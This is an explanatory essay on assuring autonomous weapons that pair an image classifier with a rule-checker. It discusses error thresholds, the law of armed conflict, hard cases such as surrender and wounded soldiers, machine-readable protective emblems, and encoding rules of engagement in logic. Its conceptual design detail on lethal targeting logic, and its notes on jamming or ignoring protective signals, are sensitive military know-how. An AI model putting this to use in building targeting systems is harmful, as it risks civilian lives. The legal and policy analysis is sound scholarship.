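# Assurance of learned classifiers in autonomous weapons targeting decisions

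## Recognition systems, rules of engagement and what assurance means

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own once a person has switched it on. Some designs divide this work between two pieces of software. One is a classifier, a model trained on examples to assign labels, such as "tank", to what a camera or radar records. The other is a rule-checker, a program with fixed logic that takes statements about the scene and returns "permitted" or "not permitted". It always gives the same answer for the same input. Before anyone uses such a weapon, engineers, lawyers and commanders have to judge whether it will behave as it should, and on what evidence.

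The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is a common starting point for defining autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they need no further input to attack. The 2012 version used the term "human operator"; Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops the word "human" but still defines an operator as a person.

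The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may still track those targets, rank them and time the shot. A missile that an officer sends against one column of vehicles is semi-autonomous, because the column is a specific group. A model of tank is not a specific group, so a drone programmed to attack any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous, even though a person chose both the valley and the model.

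States have not agreed on an international definition, though they came closer in 2026. On 4 September a United Nations group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a description of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with indiscriminate or excessively injurious effects. Roughly, the description covers any set of weapons and technical components that can together identify, select and engage a target, and kill, without a human operator intervening. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair called this a "working characterization". Türkiye said for the record that it understood the text to be descriptive and to create no new legal obligations. In November, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, the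 treaty's Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument that may or may not be legally binding.

The American and United Nations wordings overlap but differ. The directive also covers non-lethal force. Its semi-autonomous category depends on what a weapon's users intend, whereas the chair told delegates that only a weapon's capability counts, not its designers' purpose. The two wordings agree on the drone in the valley. The chair explained that a weapon that picks its own targets from within a class falls under the description.

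### One targeting decision, from sensor to action

Suppose a military authority sends an armed drone to a stretch of road with orders to attack enemy tanks there during a two-hour period. The drone's camera records an image, which to the software is a large grid of numbers. The classifier takes the grid and outputs a box around one part of it, the label "tank" and a score of 0.93. (Engineers often call a model that also locates objects a detector; "classifier" here covers both.)

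The score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how closely the input matches the patterns the model has learned for the label. It looks like a probability, but training alone does not ensure that 93 of every 100 objects with a "tank" score of 0.93 are tanks. Developers can adjust a model so that its scores behave more like probabilities.

The software then compares the score with a threshold and treats the label as true if the score is higher. If the designers have set the threshold at 0.90, an object that scored 0.91 and one that scored 0.99 both meet the condition "the object is a tank", and the rest of the system treats them the same way.

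The rule-checker needs other conditions as well. Some come from instruments that have nothing to do with recognition: a navigation receiver supplies the position and a clock supplies the time. Others, such as whether a hospital is nearby, may depend on a map, on the classifier or on both. A very simple rule might read:

*permitted = tank AND inside the area AND within the period AND NOT hospital nearby*

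"The object is a tank" is an enabling condition, one that must be true before the program permits an attack. "A hospital is nearby" is a blocking condition, which forbids the attack if true. If the program permits the attack, the weapon attacks; otherwise it holds fire. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" is a well-known proposal for such a component. U.S. policy also limits place and time. If a system cannot complete an attack within the area and period its commander intended, the Department of Defense requires it to break off or get further input from an operator.

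### Training, errors and the threshold

Developers build the classifier by training it on images that people have labelled, rather than by writing a list of instructions. The model begins as a formula with many adjustable numbers, often millions. A training program runs the formula on the labelled images, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, calls the result an "approximate mapping between inputs and outputs". Developers hold back some labelled images from training so that they can test the model on new material.

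The mapping can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an object that is not a tank but scores above the threshold, and a false negative is a tank that does not score above it. The false positive rate is the share of non-tanks labelled "tank", and the false negative rate is the share of tanks not labelled "tank".

Some invented figures show how the threshold affects both. Imagine a test on 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks.

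| Threshold | Tanks found | Tanks missed (false negatives) | Other vehicles labelled "tank" (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50 | 2 |

Raising the threshold can only remove objects from the set that the system treats as tanks. It is meant to remove trucks, but it will also remove some real tanks. For a given classifier and set of objects, a higher threshold therefore never increases false positives or reduces false negatives. To reduce both kinds of error at once, developers need a better model or a better sensor.

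The false positive rate in the table can also mislead readers about how often a tank label is wrong. At a threshold of 0.90, the system labels 18 of the 900 other vehicles as tanks, a false positive rate of 2 percent. But it labels only 98 vehicles as tanks in all, so nearly one in five of those labels is wrong. With the same classifier, that proportion would be higher where tanks are rarer.

Choosing the threshold therefore means deciding which mistakes to accept, and mathematics does not determine that choice. A threshold that no score can exceed would prevent false positives, but the weapon would never fire. The U.S. Department of Defense explicitly rules out that reading of safety in its directive, which says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. An unintended engagement is the use of force against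 people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, or civilian damage beyond what the law, the orders and the commander's intent allow. The directive does not quantify "acceptable", but it assigns an under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Whether a false positive or a false negative does the harm depends on the rule. With an enabling condition such as "the object is a tank", a false positive can release an attack on a truck, while a false negative usually means a missed target. With a blocking condition such as "the object is a hospital", a false negative means the rule does not block an attack on a hospital, while a false positive only stops an attack. A cautious designer would therefore want a high threshold for identifying tanks and a low one for hospitals. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so it is of little use for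 judging either.

### The law of armed conflict and the orders beneath it

The rules that a weapon's user must follow come from more than one place. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the treaty and customary law on conduct in war. Three of its principles bear directly on attacks:

- **Distinction.** Parties must tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities.
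- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the attacker can expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if the target turns out not to be lawful.

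The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties in the most detail. The United States, Türkiye and some other states have not joined it, but the basic principles also bind states as customary law.

Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority on when, where and how its forces may use force in a particular operation. They cannot make an unlawful attack lawful, and they are very often stricter than the law. For instance, the law might allow an attack on an enemy tank crossing a bridge, while the rules of engagement forbid it because the army needs the bridge the following week or because the government does not want fighting so close to a border. The U.S. Department of Defense requires people who use autonomous weapons to comply with rules of engagement as well as the law of war, applicable treaties and weapon safety rules.

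The difference matters to anyone who wants to put rules into software. A commander can rewrite an order so that a program can apply it, replacing "close to the border" with a distance in metres. Programmers can't rewrite the law in this way, and applying a word like "excessive" requires comparing civilian lives with military gain, which no instrument measures. Even a program that applies its orders flawlessly could permit an unlawful attack if the orders leave out something the law requires.

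### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

In engineering, verification compares a system with its specification, the written statement of what it should do. Validation compares the system, or the specification, with what its users need. Dstl describes the two checks as "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?". For example, a specification might forbid attacks within 500 metres of a hospital. A program that refuses every such attack passes verification. But if the commander also meant to protect field dressing stations, the program fails validation even though it follows the specification correctly.

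Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system behaves as it should. Dstl stresses that it is not a guarantee. The evidence comes partly from how a team developed the system and partly from tests on the finished product. For a complex system, engineers set out the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its support. Dstl also wants evidence against the system, from people who have tried to make it misbehave, and warns that a team that finds none has probably not looked hard enough. How much assurance is enough depends on how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, and how many units are used and for how long. Thousands of units in service for years need a stronger case than a handful on a short trial.

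Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a system meets a stated standard for a stated use. Ideally it rests on an assurance case, but an authority can certify a system on thin evidence. A system with a good assurance case may also go uncertified because no suitable standard exists. Directive 3000.09 requires a related decision, approval by senior officials, for many autonomous weapons.

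All of these activities require people to know which system they are talking about, and the diplomats' wording makes that harder. Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the experts replaced "functionally integrated" components with components "operating together". In a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons, one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow, so people can't necessarily know in advance which combination makes up the weapon. Sari is concerned with the legal scope of the text, but the problem is at least as awkward for testers because, as Dstl explains, a test mostly supports confidence in one specific combination of algorithm, data and hardware. If any of these changes, testing has to start again.

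### The missing specification

Conventional verification requires a specification. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes two ways to write one. A specification can define which output belongs to each input, or it can define the rules and methods that the program must follow. A sorting program is easy to specify. Given any list, it must return the same items in ascending order. Anyone can check an output against that requirement, and for a short program a mathematician can prove that every output will meet it.

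No comparable sentence exists for "tank". A person can recognise a tank in a photograph but cannot write down which grids of pixel values depict one from every angle, in fog, under netting or half behind a barn. Developers therefore train the classifier on labelled images, which take the place of a definition. According to Kroll and Berzins, the specification is implicit in the choice of data and of the quantity that training minimises. Dstl says that training data "partially expresses requirements", in this case by showing examples of what counts as a tank. The data do not specify the correct label for a picture unlike any of those examples, so a verifier has nothing to compare the output with.

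A requirement can cover the classifier as a whole, for example that it should wrongly label at most 1 percent of civilian trucks in a stated set of conditions. Testers can check this by sampling, but the requirement doesn't identify which trucks the system will get wrong, and the estimate holds only for conditions like those in the sample. Performance is usually lower in real use than in the laboratory. Kroll and Berzins argue that it is "necessarily lower", because any data set is finite and the world is not. That goes too far, since a clear day on an open road may well be easier than a hard test set.

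In the same report, Kroll and Berzins say that rule engines, like learned models, often have only an implicit specification. In their account, people supply facts and rules of deduction, an inference program combines them, and with enough rules the combined behaviour can surprise everyone. A hand-written rule-checker becomes verifiable when someone also states, separately from the program, what it must return in each case, and when the rules are few enough for that statement to be complete.

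### Why designers split the system

A designer could in principle train one large model to go straight from the camera image to "attack" or "do not attack". Like the classifier, the whole decision would then lack a written specification, even for the parts that come from orders. Splitting the system confines this problem to recognition. A separate program handles the place, the period and the list of protected sites, and people can write down and check its intended behaviour.

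The rule-checker and the classifier also fail in different ways. A fault in the rule-checker is a logical error, such as an AND where the order required an OR. It produces the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions recur. An engineer can trace it to a line of the program and correct it, and sometimes a proof can show that no such fault remains. The classifier's errors are scattered across images with no obvious pattern, and there is seldom a line to correct. Developers can retrain the model, but this may fix one error and introduce another. The natural way to assess the model is to count its mistakes on a sample that resembles the conditions of use.

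Kroll and Berzins see promise in setting firm bounds around learned behaviour, so that whatever the model does inside them is safe, but add that such claims depend on assumptions that are hard to validate. In the split design, the critical assumption is that the conditions passed to the rule-checker are true. If the object on the road is a farm truck and the classifier has scored it 0.93 as a tank, even a rule-checker with a complete proof of correctness will return "permitted", because its specification requires it.

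## What a recognition label can show about a lawful target

The farm truck was mislabelled, but a correct label can also lead to an unlawful attack. Even if the object on the road is a tank, a commander still needs to know whose tank it is, what its crew is doing and who is standing beside it. "Target recognised" can mean that the software has established the object's type, its identity or side, its present conduct, its legal status, or its surroundings. Sensors give good evidence on some of these and almost none on others.

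### What a sensor can show

Classifiers are best at recognising an object's type. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), describes the process. Sensors measure such things as heat, light, movement, shape and sound, and the weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of one kind of military vehicle. Some military hardware is easy to pick out. *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), gives submarines, warships, fighter aircraft and radar stations as examples. But an attacker cannot tell from an object's type who has it now.

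Evidence on identity or side comes from markings, uniforms and radio. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes Identification Friend or Foe, a system of coded signals that many armed forces fit to their aircraft, ships and vehicles. A valid reply is good evidence that a vehicle is friendly, but getting no reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because a farm truck carries no such equipment and a friendly tank's may be broken. The sample rule for the road had no condition for side, so it would permit an attack on a friendly tank that strayed into the area.

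Identifying conduct usually requires more than one image, because a photograph shows only a posture, while a video can show a soldier dropping a rifle or a gun turning towards a village. Pose estimation software infers from images how a person is standing or moving. It can detect that someone is lying still, but not whether that person is unconscious, asleep or waiting in ambush.

No sensor measures legal status, so people work it out from what they can see, what they know from elsewhere and what the law requires. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The law also protects civilians who take no direct part in hostilities and anyone *hors de combat*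 ("out of the fight"). The latter term covers people who are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

A camera can show how many people are in view and a map can show a nearby hospital, but neither can show who is in a cellar or who will come round the corner before the weapon arrives. Nor can they show foreseeable indirect harm, which also counts towards proportionality.

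### Five hard cases

Suppose the enemy captures one of the attacker's own tanks and uses it. The type label is correct and suggests a friendly tank, but the tank is now a lawful target. If the attacker captures an enemy tank, the label suggests an enemy even though the attacker's own soldiers are inside. New markings or a transponder may show which side is using the tank. If the tank is a wreck in a scrapyard, its type and owner may be undisputed, but it is unclear whether destroying it would bring any military advantage.

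A different problem is that a civilian carrying a rifle can look like a fighter. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons against their critics, accepts that civilians in civil wars and failed states may need to carry the same arms as fighters. Sparrow suggests that software might identify enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat source close to a radar reflection typical of a firearm. An armed shepherd would fit that description. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian. Conduct sometimes removes the doubt, for instance if the person opens fire on soldiers, but acts that look exactly alike can differ in law. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities.

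A wounded soldier's injury may be visible, but the legal test is whether he can still defend himself. A badly hurt soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. One who lies unconscious is protected, as is one who crawls towards enemy lines to surrender and get treatment. Hinck and colleagues collected drone footage from recent wars showing wounded soldiers and soldiers hiding in ambush, and they warn that a system would need to tell the two apart.

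The law forbids attacks on people who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so it matters what the attacker could have known. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* compares infantry clearing a trench, who can hear screams, with a pilot overhead, who cannot. Courts judge each on the information reasonably available, and the article applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, based on their sensors and distance from the fighting. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the commander also chose the weapon, and a rule that expected less of weapons with poor sensors would reward choosing them. The ICRC takes the much stricter view that using weapons that cannot recognise the helpless, particularly in swarms, may breach the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

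The law prescribes no single gesture for surrender, and conventions differ. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as an offer to negotiate. In sensor data, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may also look like one who is about to shoulder it. Sparrow argues that recognising surrender means recognising that the soldier intends to stop fighting and submit, intends others to see this, and intends to make it unreasonable for anyone to miss it. A soldier who only pretends to surrender, which the law treats as perfidy, gives the same signal without intending to stop fighting.

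Defenders of the weapons answer that the treaty protects someone who "clearly expresses" surrender, so the burden is on the person surrendering and the attacker need not infer unexpressed intent. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that machines can reliably recognise raised hands and discarded weapons, and that some existing platforms already do. This answer works well for a soldier standing in the open, but less well for aircraft, which signal surrender by waggling their wings, or ships, which lower their flags. Designers would have to provide for every such convention in advance. A drone also can't take prisoners. Sparrow points out that soldiers who surrendered to one might be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time, which could make both sides suspect every later surrender.

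Sparrow sets out three possible standards for how reliably an autonomous weapon would have to recognize surrender: as well as human soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. If the purpose of the rule is to reduce suffering, matching real soldiers may be enough. If each surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked, matching real soldiers looks too low a standard, because armies already expect more of their troops than troops always deliver. Sparrow does not choose among the three standards, but testers have to because they need a figure to test against.

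A classifier may correctly label a vehicle bearing a red cross as an ambulance, but a camera cannot see through its doors to detect that it is carrying troops to the front. Even with proof of misuse, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to give a warning, and time to heed it where appropriate, before the vehicle loses its protection. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a similar problem with a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus's status changes twice, though it may look the same throughout.

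### The argument that a classifier cannot apply distinction

Critics build a general argument on cases like these. Human Rights Watch (2024) traces its own version to *Losing Humanity*, a report that it published with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic in 2012. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- Whether someone or something is a lawful target depends on context and often on intent.
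- Context and intent are not visible features.
- A classifier learns only features present in its data.
- Therefore a classifier cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and nobody may delegate distinction to it.

The ICRC argues that determining a target's legal status requires judgements of conduct, intent and causality, which nobody can turn into formulas or numbers for a target profile. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) stresses intent because fighters in modern wars often shed their uniforms, so attackers have to judge people's intentions to tell fighters from civilians.

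A recognition label may sometimes be enough to show that a target is lawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that when the aim is to destroy equipment, distinction is often mainly a matter of recognizing an object, such as a tank, a fighter jet or a bunker. With people, a weapon could attack only those whose conduct makes their status plain and treat everyone else as a civilian. The article concedes that this would miss lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by telephone and people who carry supplies to combat units, all of whom may be taking a direct part in hostilities. An attacker who misses them forgoes some lawful targets but does not endanger civilians by doing so.

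That reply is strong because it removes the need to classify everybody, but it works only if visible conduct settles whether someone is a lawful target. The safest version is very narrow. Sparrow considers a proposal to let autonomous weapons attack only forces that are firing at that moment, since they have plainly not surrendered. Enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon was near, which they may lawfully do, and the weapon would lose much of its military value.

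Soldiers cannot see intent either, and infer it from behaviour. Sparrow sees no reason in principle why machines could not do the same, but in 2015 expected them to have difficulty with it for perhaps several decades. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, and that forecast is now the weakest part of the case. A system can predict behaviour from past examples without feeling anything, so Human Rights Watch's stronger claim, that machines would misread people because they have no emotions of their own, is hard to accept as it stands.

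Better models won't answer the central part of the objection. If two scenes produce the same sensor record but differ in legal status, as the two thefts might, a classifier that receives only that record must give both the same label. A person could do no better from the same screen alone, but may know things that are not on it, such as what happened in the village yesterday, and can wait or ask. The comparison between human and machine therefore depends heavily on what information each has, and on whether the weapon holds fire when its information is insufficient.

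Developers can give a classifier more of that information. Hinck and colleagues propose combining daylight and thermal cameras and adding posture, signs of injury, position and the course of the war. The model still learns only from its data, but the data can contain a good deal of context. Labelling is a bigger problem, because somebody has to mark each training example as "surrendering" or "not surrendering", and when states disagree about what a white flag means, there is no agreed answer to record. Hinck and colleagues suggest taking examples from internet videos, computer games and films, but a film scene shows what the director thought surrender looks like. They also acknowledge that many protections depend on context that is hard to formalise.

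Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would also depend on the premise that the weapon itself has to decide who is a lawful target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* denies this, arguing that the law of distinction mainly governs attacks, which people carry out. A bomb can't distinguish anything, yet nobody concludes that all bombing is unlawful. The commander has to choose a time, a place and a weapon that together respect the law. The ICRC agrees that humans must make the legal judgement and remain accountable for it, but disagrees about how much they can know when they switch the weapon on. In its view, they must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period of use.

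This affects how designers of a split system name conditions, as well as how many they use. The name "the object scored above 0.90 as a tank" describes what the classifier did, but calling the same condition "the object is a lawful target" would state a legal conclusion that the classifier did not reach. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against substituting statistical inference for qualitative legal judgement. The briefing covers software that advises human decision-makers and expressly excludes autonomous weapons, but a badly named condition would make the same substitution.

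### Restricting the targets and the place

Limiting weapons to targets whose status seldom changes helps commanders who have to judge possible strikes in advance. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, military radars, tanks and warships. This would exclude objects that become military objectives through location, purpose or use, such as a hotel that houses troops for a week. The two categories also differ in how easily a sensor can confuse them with civilian objects. A profile for a type of military submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over will also match the trucks of fleeing civilians.

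Restricting a weapon to military objects such as tanks makes object type a much better guide to legal status, though still an imperfect one. The ICRC counts armoured personnel carriers among the objects that are generally military by nature. But Hinck and colleagues note that armies use several models, including the American M113 and the German Fuchs, both for combat and as ambulances. Their photograph of two British armoured vehicles of the same model, one belonging to engineers and the other to medics, shows that the two differ mainly in a few small red crosses. Tank crews can also surrender, so restricting a weapon to tanks reduces the problem of civilian status far more than the problem of surrender.

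Narrowing the operating domain, the places and conditions for which a system is meant to work, helps in a similar way. According to GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, identification should be simpler in a demilitarised zone because civilians are absent, while at the front line the weapon must make split-second judgements about who is fighting. In cities, fighters and civilians mix, and GIGA concludes that autonomous systems cannot reliably tell them apart there. Sparrow gives anti-submarine warfare as an example of an easy domain, because a weapon is very unlikely to meet a civilian vessel that resembles its target. The ICRC says that most autonomous weapons in use today already operate where civilians are absent or kept out, and that almost all have a human supervisor.

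The time between launch and strike also matters. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which strike soon after launch, from those on a "long leash", which may search for hours. The person who launches a tight-leash weapon can take responsibility for checking whether the target has surrendered, but the target of a long-leash weapon has plenty of time to surrender after a person last checks.

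The two sides disagree about expected errors. For example, a weapon that targets armoured vehicles might be used in an area where it will probably mistake some construction machinery for them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* holds that this use may still be lawful if destroying the armour is important enough, no more discriminating weapon is available and the risk to civilians is not excessive. The ICRC considers almost the same case an indiscriminate attack, because the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes.

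*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the hypothetical example of an enemy headquarters in a city, with many soldiers and five to ten civilian staff inside. A bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate, and argues that using the drone is lawful and that choosing the bomb instead would be illegal. Critics would answer that the drone picks out individual civilians and shoots them. The disagreement is over what counts as an attack. The article treats the whole operation as an attack on the headquarters, so it considers these deaths incidental. The ICRC treats each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a person or object as a separate attack, and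 on that view the drone attacks each civilian it mistakes for a soldier.

The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack. The drone's advantage in the example is real, but it depends on comparing the drone with a bomb that would itself be lawful, and on the target being a single building known to be a headquarters. The example gives little support for using a drone to patrol a district looking for people with rifles.

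The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people because it finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which they would not create a significant risk of violations. It would allow other autonomous weapons, subject to rules on targets, place, duration and supervision. According to Al-Monitor (2026), its president and the United Nations Secretary-General warned in August 2026 that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line". Human Rights Watch also wants to ban weapons that target people, and any that operate without meaningful human control. It objects to reducing people to proxies such as weight, heat or sound, which it calls "digital dehumanization". A more accurate classifier would not resolve this objection, because it is one of principle.

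Opponents of a general ban want lawyers to judge each use in its setting. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the loop* (2013), an early legal defence of autonomous weapons, says the law balances fighting effectively against limiting harm and was never meant to ensure a fair fight. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* accepts that some systems will be unfit for some places but rejects any conclusion about autonomous weapons as a class. Its case is most convincing for attacks on military equipment in areas without civilians, where the ICRC would also permit some use.

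### Protective emblems that sensors can read

Another approach is to make protected people and places easier to recognise. The red cross is a visual sign, and a weapon that relies on radar or a blurred thermal image may not detect it. Hinck and colleagues, whose work the German defence ministry funded, propose an emblem that works across several kinds of sensor. They distinguish active recognition, in which the protected site sends out a signal, from passive recognition, in which the weapon must detect a painted emblem, a stretcher party or a wounded soldier unaided.

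In the active version, a hospital would constantly broadcast its position and a secure code by radar. An approaching weapon would receive the signal, work out its own position by satellite navigation, and check a database to see whether a protected site exists there and whether the code is genuine. It would then send a short-range radio signal to a tag at the hospital, and break off the attack if the tag replied. The broadcast could in some cases arrive up to 30 seconds before a missile does, perhaps long enough to begin an evacuation. Hinck and colleagues suggest that if the weapon cannot reach the database, a human could decide.

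One proposal for discouraging fakes is to use digital certificates like those that browsers use to check websites. The ICRC is suggested as the central authority that would issue the certificates and could revoke them after misuse. A typical certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, but a passive radio tag holds only about one, so engineers would have to shrink the certificate for some uses.

Moving units are harder to identify, because a database can't list a fixed position for them and a medic on foot can't carry a radar beacon. Hinck and colleagues consider putting radio tags on all weapons instead, so that a weapon system would treat anyone without a tag as protected. Manufacturers worldwide would have to tag every new rifle, armies would have to refit every old one, and the tags might help an enemy find troops. A tag also stays on the rifle when its owner surrenders. Sparrow considers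 a related idea, "surrender beacons" for all military units, but doubts they would fully solve the problem.

Hinck and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. A signal that stops attacks automatically would be more tempting to misuse than a painted cross, and witnesses could not photograph the misuse. An enemy could jam the signal or build weapons that ignore it. The scheme also needs almost every state and manufacturer to take part, and it would threaten the privacy of soldiers and civilians by tracking them continuously.

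Within those limits, an authenticated signal would give a rule-checker better evidence than an image classifier's guess. It would suit a blocking condition or a minimal veto system, which can only stop an attack. The absence of a signal would not show that a target is lawful, since the law protects a hospital whether or not it displays an emblem. A valid certificate also cannot show what is happening inside, because an ambulance full of troops could broadcast a genuine one.

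## Writing rules of engagement that a machine can check

A hospital's authenticated signal can stop an attack only if someone has written a rule that uses it. Officers write orders for people, who fill the gaps with training and common sense. Suppose the orders for the drone on the road were "Destroy enemy tanks near the bridge tonight. Stay clear of the hospital, and get approval before firing." A lieutenant could follow these orders, but a program could not unless someone first defined "near", "tonight", "clear" and "approval" for it.

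### From an order to a rule

To make the order checkable, its authors have to define each term and turn it into a condition that is either true or false. They have to name a source for each condition, such as an instrument, a database, a message or a classifier. They also have to state whether the result is a permission or a prohibition, and what happens when a source gives no answer. With invented figures, the conditions might look like this:

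| Words in the order | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "tanks" | The object scored above 0.90 as a tank | Classifier |
| "enemy" | No friendly vehicle is within 1 km of the object | Position reports less than two minutes old |
| "near the bridge" | The object is inside a marked area | Navigation receiver and map |
| "tonight" | The weapon will strike between 21:00 and 04:00 | Clock |
| "clear of the hospital" | No hospital is within 500 metres of the object | Map and classifier |
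| "get approval" | A named officer approved an attack on this object in the last ten minutes | Signed radio message |

The second row already leaves out part of the order's meaning, because a vehicle with no friendly forces around it may belong to the enemy or to no one. Whoever approves the rule has to notice this gap, since the program will not detect it.

Unknown conditions are easy to overlook, especially when they are meant to block an attack. The sample rule for the road contained "NOT hospital nearby". If the map fails to load, a program that treats every missing statement as false will evaluate "NOT hospital nearby" as true, and the fault will help to release an attack. A safer program uses three values: true, false and unknown. Applying NOT to an unknown statement also gives unknown. A rule whose conditions are joined by AND is false if any condition is false; otherwise, it is unknown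 if any condition is unknown. The designers then decide whether "unknown" means "not permitted" or "ask a person".

A machine can check a rule that requires no hospital to be present only if its data sources distinguish between finding nothing and being unable to look. A classifier returns the same empty list whether it finds no hospital in a clear image or is given an image of cloud. The system therefore needs a check that the image is usable before it treats "no hospital detected" as an answer.

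### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Logicians can write orders in deontic logic, which extends the ordinary logic of AND, OR and NOT with operators for what someone must, may or must not do. If *p* is a statement, O(*p*) means that *p* is obligatory, P(*p*) that it is permitted and F(*p*) that it is forbidden. Each operator can be defined using the others. F(*p*) is the same as O(¬*p*), an obligation that *p* not happen, and P(*p*) is the same as ¬F(*p*).

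Take the rule "Do not fire without the commander's approval". Let *a* stand for "the commander has approved" and *f* for "the weapon fires". In symbols, the rule is:

¬*a* → F(*f*)

If the commander has not approved, firing is forbidden. It does not follow that approval makes firing permissible, since some other rule may still forbid it. A rule-checker must give an answer in every case, however, so designers usually add that anything not expressly permitted is forbidden. The sample rule for the road does this with a double arrow, which means "if and only if":

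P(*f*) ↔ *t* ∧ *i* ∧ *w* ∧ ¬*h*

Here *t* means that the object is a tank, *i* that it is inside the area, *w* that the time is within the period and *h* that a hospital is nearby; ∧ means AND. The two rules contradict each other when all four conditions hold and the commander has not approved, because the road rule permits firing and the approval rule forbids it. The drafters can add *a* to the list of conditions or state that a prohibition always overrides a permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that several existing languages for access control in computer systems can order competing rules in this way.

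Obligations are harder to express in a program that outputs only "permitted" or "not permitted". "Warn the vessel before firing" can be written as a condition for firing, namely that a warning has gone out and sixty seconds have passed. "Report every contact within five minutes" can't, because a weapon can break that rule by doing nothing, so a separate component has to send the report. To meet the legal duty to call off an attack when circumstances change, the program must keep checking the rules after launch for as long as the weapon can still turn away.

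The notation also has some well-known oddities. In standard deontic logic, "the crew must send a warning" implies "the crew must send a warning or open fire", which the crew could satisfy by opening fire. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) complain in passing that deontic approaches often run into philosophical problems and are hard to scale or deploy. The oddities matter for software that derives new obligations from old ones, and much less for a rule-checker that evaluates a fixed list of conditions. Arkin's ethical governor, for example, borrows the categories of obligation and prohibition for its constraints.

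### Rules that translate well and rules that do not

Boundaries, time windows and required authorisations are the easiest rules to express in a form a machine can check, because it can use a positioning receiver, a clock or a signed message to do so. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) gives no-fly zones, time limits and permissions as its examples of constraints on a robot. Blycha and colleagues, who write mainly about commercial software, give a similar list, including thresholds, limits of scope and expiry dates.

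Even these rules need careful drafting. A boundary may apply to the drone, to its target or to the area the explosion will reach. If the permitted period ends while a missile is in the air, the order has to specify whether the missile may continue. An approval may cover one vehicle or the whole column. People tend to discover such questions only when they try to write the rule down, which is itself a benefit of writing it. Once they have answered them, the program will apply the answers the same way every time.

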